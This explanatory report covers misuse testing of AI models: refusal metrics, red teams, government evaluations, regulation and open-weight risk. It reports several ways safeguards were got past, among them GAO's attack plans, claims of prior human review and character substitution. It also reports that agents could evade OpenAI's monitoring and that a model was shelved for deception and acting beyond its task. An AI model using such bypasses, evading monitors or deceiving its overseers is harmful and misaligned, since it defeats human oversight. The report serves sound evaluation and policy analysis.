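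The 5% is the least certain of these numbers. A red team can measure how long a bypass takes, but not how long a real attacker would keep trying. Attackers who persist may also be more capable than the rest, so the average benefit could be wrong for them. And once someone publishes a working bypass, others can copy in a few minutes what took 50 hours to develop. The institute therefore wants developers to keep measuring the risk after release, for example by paying outsiders to report bypasses, and to strengthen the safeguards or change the terms of access if the risk rises too far.

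### Compliance and refusal rates

Testers write requests that break the developer's rules, send them to the system and grade the answers. The harmful compliance rate is the percentage of these requests that the system fulfils. Some developers report the percentage of harmless responses instead. The wrongful refusal rate, or over-refusal rate, is the percentage of legitimate requests that the system refuses. Both measures are necessary because a system that refuses every request would have a harmful compliance rate of zero but would be useless.

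Anthropic tests single requests separately from longer conversations, in which a user can approach a harmful goal gradually. It also has separate tests for child safety and for malicious use of agents.

Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations and rarely refused benign requests about sensitive subjects. It handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's chat site, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to each conversation. A compliance rate therefore describes a particular product, and a company that builds on the same model without those instructions may get worse results. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests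 and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Even a filter with a low error rate can block many legitimate requests, because most users have no harmful intent. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

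When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it accepted some interference with legitimate requests, saying that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and that they were stricter than ideal. In August, it changed the biology safeguards to interfere less with everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 then handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. That is a big improvement for legitimate users, but the figure alone doesn't show whether more harmful requests now get through. A developer has to measure both error rates on the same version to find that out.

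In cybersecurity, testers may disagree about which refusals are wrongful. A security professional hired to test a company's defences breaks in the same way a criminal would. As Anthropic points out, the difference is who is doing the work and whether they are authorised, and a classifier can't reliably determine either from the text of a request. Anthropic decided to block such work in Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. By November, it was inviting organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for Mythos 5.2, which lacks some of Fable's restrictions. The safeguards then depend partly on identity checks, which testers also have to examine because an attacker with a convincing application wouldn't need a jailbreak.

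A developer can also permit the part of an activity that helps defenders most. Opus 5 will look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, a technique Anthropic says attackers use more often. The block also applies to defenders who have only the compiled program.

### Expert hours and bug bounties

Red teams test how a system copes with a person who reads each refusal and tries something else, which a fixed set of requests can't do. One measure of their results is how many hours skilled testers need to defeat a safeguard. That number means little unless readers know who the testers were, what access they had and what they achieved. The achievement matters because a trick that obtains one answer is much less serious than one that works for almost any question.

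In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders to report ways to bypass its safeguards. This brings in more people than the company could employ, and therefore more ideas, and it can continue after release. But the number of reports is hard to interpret, because a higher reward can produce more reports even if the safeguards haven't changed.

According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The score depends on four measures, including how much ability the attacker gains and how wide a range of tasks that ability covers. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is reassuring only to the extent that capable people looked for one.

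Anthropic considered Fable 5's safeguards robust enough for public release, but a jailbreak reported after the launch prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles techniques that nobody has reported yet.

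### What 1,000 attempts without a failure can prove

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get harmful help and every one fails. The true failure rate of the safeguards could still be above zero, and we can calculate how far above. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of getting through and the attempts are independent, the probability that none of them gets through is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

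*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The test is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. If users make a million similar attempts, up to about 3,000 could succeed. Testers can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million attempts without a failure.

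Even this bound applies only if the test attempts resemble what attackers will do. A thousand rewordings of 20 questions are not 1,000 independent attempts, since a filter that recognises one version will probably recognise the others. The larger problem is that attackers adapt. They notice which words trigger a refusal, change them and build on whatever partly worked, rather than picking requests at random from the testers' list.

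If one phrasing in 100,000 defeats a filter, a random test of 1,000 phrasings has a 99% chance of missing it. An attacker who searches methodically may find it much sooner than by chance, and can then share it. The filter fails every time for anyone who has the phrasing, even though the test correctly showed a very low failure rate for random requests. Developers therefore need red teams and bug bounties as well as large automated tests. Red teams and bug bounties target the worst case instead of the average, though they don't give a statistical guarantee.

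### Covert tests of four services

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned two of the services to each scenario, and investigators tried to get a plan from each service. GAO released the results in November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

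All four services produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, including a method and a specific target, in less than 12 hours each. The safeguards responded in every case by refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. To prevent misuse, it withheld the prompts, the details of the plans and which service had produced each plan.

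The companies told GAO that they use several layers of protection and had improved their safeguards since the tests, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Tests from the spring can't show whether the safeguards have improved since. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. Anthropic also said it designs its safeguards assuming that any single one can fail.

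One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. Its representatives said the model had given benign answers to about a third, refused a third, and steered the user towards something less harmful in the rest. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still obtained the information they wanted. Both accounts can be true, since most answers may have been acceptable and an attacker needs only enough of the others to assemble a plan. Scoring each prompt separately would have made this service look much safer than the outcome did.

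GAO's tests are strong evidence against any claim that these safeguards reliably stopped a determined user. The investigators also faced the same account suspensions as any other customer, a safeguard that laboratory tests often leave out. But GAO tested each service only once, on one scenario, so the results don't show how often such attempts succeed and aren't a sound basis for ranking the services.

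How much danger the services added is harder to judge. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but said the services had turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The study didn't measure the time saved, because nobody tried to make the same plans with only a search engine. The testers also didn't have to obtain materials, build a device or avoid arrest. They were government investigators, and GAO noted that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

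Authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, ABC News reported. These cases make GAO's scenario more plausible, although they don't establish that the gunmen would have failed without AI.

### Image abuse and the law on testing for it

Some of the most common misuse requires no skill. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January, xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

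These users made their requests in plain language, so a few dozen ordinary test requests should have revealed the problem. Either nobody ran such a test or the company did not act on the result. The wording of the requirement also matters, because the system could have scored perfectly on a test set containing only requests for full nudity and still put strangers in transparent bikinis.

Testing whether a model can produce indecent images of children may itself be a crime. British law prohibits making such images, and there was no general exception for testing models. Testers could switch off the image generator and check whether a filter blocks the written request, but they would not learn what the model produces when the filter fails. They could also check separately whether a model can make adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children, but they would have to infer whether it can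 combine the two.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to remove this obstacle. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child abuse images. The testers could also check for safeguards against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The proposal did not require developers to run these tests, and the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be mandatory.

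## Testing by governments and independent evaluators

A model's developer usually chooses the misuse tests, runs them and interprets the results, and it loses money if it delays a release. Even a careful developer must make judgments that could go either way, as Anthropic did when it placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel weapons. An outside evaluator with no stake in the release can repeat the tests, try others and question the conclusion.

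Some outsiders also know things that the developer doesn't. The UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that state bodies are especially well placed to use national security information in their tests. A security agency might know, for example, which step has defeated a group that wants a chemical weapon, and could check whether a model helps with that step. Private evaluators offer specialist skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped write the Virology Capabilities Test that Anthropic uses, and METR specialises in testing how well models carry out long tasks by themselves.

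The UK institute also warned that the science was too immature for outside tests to certify a system as safe. The warning dates from before February 2025 but still holds, because outside testers' failure to get dangerous help from a model proves no more than the same failure by its developer.

### From agreement to report

An evaluation of an unreleased model normally begins with a voluntary agreement, which has to protect both sides. The evaluator will see commercial secrets and may learn how to get harmful help from the model. The AI Security Institute therefore gives each major company and each pre-release exercise a code name, and shares information only with staff who need it. It also wants companies to guarantee they won't log its tests, so the questions can't end up in a later model's training data.

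The institute does as much work as it can before the model arrives. Its staff write down the method, the scoring and the kinds of claims they expect to make, and senior researchers review a draft of the report. This saves time later and makes it harder for the evaluators to decide which results matter after they have seen them.

The institute then asks for the version of the model that the developer plans to release and a helpful-only version. It also wants to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model, because testing only the release version would miss some of what the model can do. Talking with the developer's own testers also helps, since they know which prompts and tools bring out the model's best performance.

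Testing proceeds in tiers, and worrying or surprising results in one tier lead to the next.

| Tier | Main methods | Purpose | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests | Find possible concerns quickly | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2 | Manual elicitation, new attacks, some expert red teaming | Draw meaningful conclusions when ability seems to have risen | 1–2 weeks |
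| 3 | Full expert red teaming, sometimes trials with people | Examine a large jump in ability or a serious concern | Several weeks |

The institute described these tiers as an ideal it was working towards. Testing a model that needed all three could take well over a month. The institute didn't yet know how reliably a quick test predicts the result of a slower one, so a misleadingly low score in the first tier could end testing too early.

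The evaluator then reports to the developer, ideally with enough time left to fix any problems. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes how US government testers got past safeguards on Anthropic's models by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then patched both weaknesses. This is good evidence that outside testing can improve a product, although it doesn't show how many other weaknesses remained.

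Evaluators publish their results last, if at all. They can release their overall findings while withholding anything that would help an attacker, as GAO did with its covert tests.

### The US centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By late October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

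The centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

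Forty evaluations is a lot of experience for a young organisation, but the count doesn't measure how thorough the tests were or how often a developer changed its plans because of them, and outsiders have had little chance to find out. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June report in the Wall Street Journal that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre resume, arguing in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that open findings help other researchers and that NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, could work alongside the centre. The centre still published some work, including a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that it released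 with the UK institute on 23 July.

The centre is independent of the companies but subject to political influence. SecureWorld notes that it has no permanent legal standing. One director, Collin Burns, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and gave up Anthropic equity to take the job. Burns lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to the connection with Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

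According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre evaluates models for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure US dominance of international standards. These added duties may make it awkward for the centre to publish a damaging report on a leading American model.

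In October, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it built with the centre. Most of the questions, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could produce either a useful or a dangerous material, could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tried the questions on about 30 models. Typical accuracy was about 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

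These results are better evidence of the models' judgement than of uplift, because nobody measured whether the answers helped a novice do more. The centre is also working on that problem. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift ("SI" is short for superintelligence).

### The June order and the unpublished framework

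*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

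Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline in early August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House presented it to companies on 4 August. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so what the public knows comes mainly from people who attended briefings.

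Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing these sources, that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. The sources also said that the government would keep models in high-security environments during the review and log who uses them. According to them, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release.

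Testing a nearly finished model gives results that are more likely to hold for the product, but it leaves the developer less time to respond to them. The UK institute has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model instead. This would give its evaluators more time, but they would have to show that the two models were similar enough for the results to carry over.

The framework's greatest limitation for preventing misuse is that it covers only cyber risks. A model could pass every test and still help someone plan a poisoning or write fraudulent messages. Tests for biological and chemical weapons still depend on the US centre's separate agreements with developers. There are also doubts about the cyber testing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge, has lost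 a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to making outside testing compulsory. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Providers can do this themselves, but those that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test these models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

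The commitment lets a signatory do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searches early and finds no one qualified. The second exception is reasonable, because a company can't hire evaluators if none are available, but it also weakens the rule when many companies need evaluators and there are too few.

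California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply by reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes regular independent evaluation as a step beyond both laws.

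The two state laws also cover catastrophes rather than everyday abuse. SB 53 applies to risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. A model that makes it easy to produce fake nudes of classmates could do a great deal of harm without triggering these duties.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

Anthropic has asked for stricter rules for itself and its competitors. The framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026) would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would also let the government block or delay a dangerous release. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion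 on AI research and development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the leading companies. Under his proposal, the government could also block risky training, so it could act before a model exists. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

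David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Small competitors can't spread the cost of lawyers and evaluators over billions of dollars in revenue, as large companies can. In October, Sacks had objected more specifically to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

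The complaint about the threshold has merit, because a fixed number will cover more companies each year as computing power gets cheaper. Lawmakers can address this by raising the number over time or by exempting companies below a certain size, as Anthropic's June framework did. The broader charge is harder to assess, because Anthropic would benefit if the rules burdened smaller rivals but would also have to obey them and give the government power to stop its releases. Its motive for proposing the rules doesn't determine whether they would prevent harm.

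Keeping the rules voluntary doesn't prevent capture either. Three of the largest developers commented on the White House framework before anyone else could read it, whereas a small company can at least read a public law and argue against it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the preview of the framework largely left out open-source developers.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Companies would then pay for the harm their products cause and could decide how best to avoid it. This might work well for a faulty medical chatbot, but it is much less suited to deliberate misuse, where the company can blame the criminal and the victim may never learn which model was involved. The damage from an engineered pandemic would also be more than any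 company could pay.

### Time, consent, payment and secrecy

Even a compulsory test can be too short to be useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory evaluation by the US centre before release. The centre could not block a model, and developers could release it if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on the centre's staffing. But without a deadline, an understaffed agency could delay a harmless product for months. One compromise would be a short standard review that lengthens automatically if early tests find a warning sign, which would fit the UK institute's system of tiers.

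An evaluator that needs a company's consent has a reason to soften its criticism, because the company can offer less access next time or stop inviting it. Covert tests like GAO's avoid this problem, but investigators can run them only on products that are already public, and they never see the model without its safeguards. A legal right of access would let evaluators test models before release without the company's consent. It would also give a government agency, or a private firm acting for it, copies of some of the world's most valuable and dangerous software, so it would need strict security rules.

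Payment can also compromise an evaluator, because a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can switch to a more lenient one the following year. Anthropic's June proposal has this weakness because developers would engage the evaluators themselves, but it also asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private evaluation industry from scratch.

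The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers' money. They would also provide a check on the NSA, which currently both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. But the government funds the centres, and they already work for the agencies they would be checking, so they would be less independent of the state than of the companies.

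The case for secrecy is that models can learn published questions, which is why Scale AI kept DualChem's private, and that publication can show attackers which weaknesses the government has found. Neither reason justifies keeping everything else secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public won't learn the White House framework's criteria, which companies it covers or which partners get early access. The government could publish all of these, and a summary of the results, without revealing any test questions. Jake Taylor, who set up the US centre and now runs an AI company, calls for public, standardised tests in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). Public tests would let outsiders check one another's work, but evaluators would still need some private questions.

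The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has proposed embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. This could ease the shortage of time, because the evaluators could follow a model through its development instead of receiving it a few weeks before release. They could also look for problems that testing a finished model would not reveal, such as staff ignoring a warning or rerunning an evaluation until they got the result they wanted.

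METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) illustrates what such access can achieve. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways in which an agent could avoid monitoring. They also discovered that, when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers were looking for misbehaviour by the agents rather than misuse by customers, but an outsider who could only send questions to the finished model would have had little chance of finding this gap.

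Embedded evaluators would still need protection from the company. They would work beside its staff every day, might hope for a job there and would probably have to sign confidentiality agreements. It would help to rotate them regularly, fund them from outside the company and give them a contract that lets them publish their conclusions without its approval. But they would still depend on the company's goodwill if it could end the arrangement whenever it liked. Amodei's plan would legally require companies to accept evaluators, which is its main advantage over the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2026.

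## How test results shape the release, and why open weights are a special case

After testing a model's abilities and safeguards, a developer can release the model to everyone, restrict who may use it or what it will do, delay it until the safeguards improve, or withhold it. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, or the developer can't rule that out, the choice depends on how well the safeguards work.

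At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic says it may look less closely at whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place, because less depends on the answer. This is sensible for a model that runs on the company's own servers. The decision to release an open-weight model, however, depends almost entirely on how dangerous the model is without safeguards, because users can remove them.

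### One model in two versions

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 but considered it too good at finding software flaws for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that, in one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed Windows flaw. Organisations that take weeks to install security updates would have little defence against attacks written that quickly.

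In June, Anthropic released the next model in two versions. Fable 5 has classifiers that block risky work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Mythos 5 is available to vetted partners without the relevant safeguards. Anthropic's apps notify users when an older model answers a blocked request. Developers using the API get a refusal with the reason for it, and can choose to have the older model answer instead.

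Anthropic had planned to hide one set of blocks from users, those on requests for help with building advanced AI models, but dropped the plan after a backlash. Visible blocks are fairer to honest users, who would otherwise not know why they had received a poor answer, but they also show attackers which wordings the classifier catches.

Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that the programme had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. Each new member can find and fix more flaws, but its staff and accounts also give attackers more potential targets.

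A small number of biology researchers were to get access later. According to CMOtech UK, their version would have no biology and chemistry safeguards but would keep the cybersecurity ones. This limits the damage if the vetting fails, since someone who poses as a vaccine researcher doesn't also get a hacking tool. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over several requests. This retention is a real drawback for business customers with confidential data.

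Anthropic accepted some remaining risk. It thought a determined, well-funded state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biology abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, but it did not believe such states were prioritizing this.

The first serious trouble came from the public version. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, including those it employed in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending the model for everyone. The order reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that unlocked some of the blocked cyber abilities.

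Anthropic replied that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, pointed out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to publish, so the public version would be dangerous too if people could easily get past its safeguards. Whether the release was reasonable therefore depends on how much skill the jailbreak took and how much it unlocked, and neither is clear from the public accounts.

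The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

### Staged, shelved and paused releases

A developer can also widen access in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September, after further tests, that the model had crossed the "critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each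 step.

OpenAI released the model anyway, with stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got it first, paying customers were to follow within days, and only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI said that the model resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it had trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk. An early-access period of a few days can reveal obvious faults, but it is too short to show what patient attackers will be able to do.

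OpenAI made a different decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions.

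These tests measured alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. OpenAI did not shelve the model because criminals might misuse it. The case still matters for misuse testing because it shows that a poor result can stop a commercial launch only weeks before the planned date. The decision may have been easier than most, since OpenAI already sold GPT-6 Astra and could compare the two models directly. Deciding whether a model crosses a misuse threshold usually requires a harder judgement about what attackers could do.

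OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Developers have less reason to announce the models they withhold than the ones they release, so nobody outside these companies can count how often tests stop a launch.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his statement that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

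The pause on general release affects models that already exist. It is separate from the six-week delay that Amodei announced at the same time, although CyberScoop treats the pause as part of that delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains that the delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, for the company's next model. The delay was mainly meant to secure the weights against theft and improve alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it.

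That pause makes sense because a filter that was adequate for the last model may be inadequate for the next, even if it works as well as before. If people who got past the classifiers would do twice as much harm with the new model, the classifiers would have to let through half as many harmful requests to keep the risk the same.

Outsiders can't check the standard itself, because Amodei's quoted statement gives no error rate for the classifiers and no target that would end the pause. Some may be able to judge whether the improvement is real, since Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcements. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% at the next market opening (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), although one day's trading is weak evidence that caution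 is profitable.

### What changes when the weights are public

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 after the June jailbreak and bring it back with a new classifier because every request went through its servers. If it had published the model's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before the government acted, and the new classifier would not have affected those copies.

In the earlier invented example of 200 would-be attackers, safeguards reduced the expected number of extra attacks from four to 0.2 a year. If the provider publishes the weights, that number rises back towards four, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the altered model with everyone else.

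Testers therefore have to estimate what the model could do after someone has deliberately made it more dangerous. Besides removing its refusals, an attacker can train it on specialist material, connect it to a search engine or build software that helps it through long tasks, and each of these can add abilities the published model didn't have.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 on gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In July, it postponed the release for the second time that summer to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025).

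Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They played the part of a capable attacker and fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They first trained it to stop refusing requests. For biology, they then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a biological threat, and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

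OpenAI compared the altered model with its own o3, which was available only as a service, and with leading open-weight models. The altered model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the altered model had not reached High capability, and the company published the original model's weights in August 2025.

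This is much better evidence than a test of the model's refusals would have been. OpenAI's staff knew the model well and had better training tools than most attackers, so a criminal group in 2025 would probably not have done better. But the weights stay available while methods for improving them advance. Someone in 2027 could train the same model on a much stronger model's answers, or run it with software that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it.

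A slightly weaker open-weight model could be more useful to an attacker than o3, because OpenAI could monitor o3's users. OpenAI's conclusion depends more on the finding that the altered model stayed below the High threshold than on the finding that it was weaker than o3.

### Marginal risk

Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models is a way of estimating its marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models, search engines and books. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that debates about open weights should concern this added danger. They set out six steps for assessing it:

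1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Consider the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but so can a person, and email services already filter messages by sender, links and attachments. Showing that the model writes good fraudulent emails is therefore only the first step. To show marginal risk, an analyst would need evidence that criminals using the model send more messages, get more of them past the filters or deceive more people. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in early 2024 was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for several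 kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, though this doesn't mean the risk was low.

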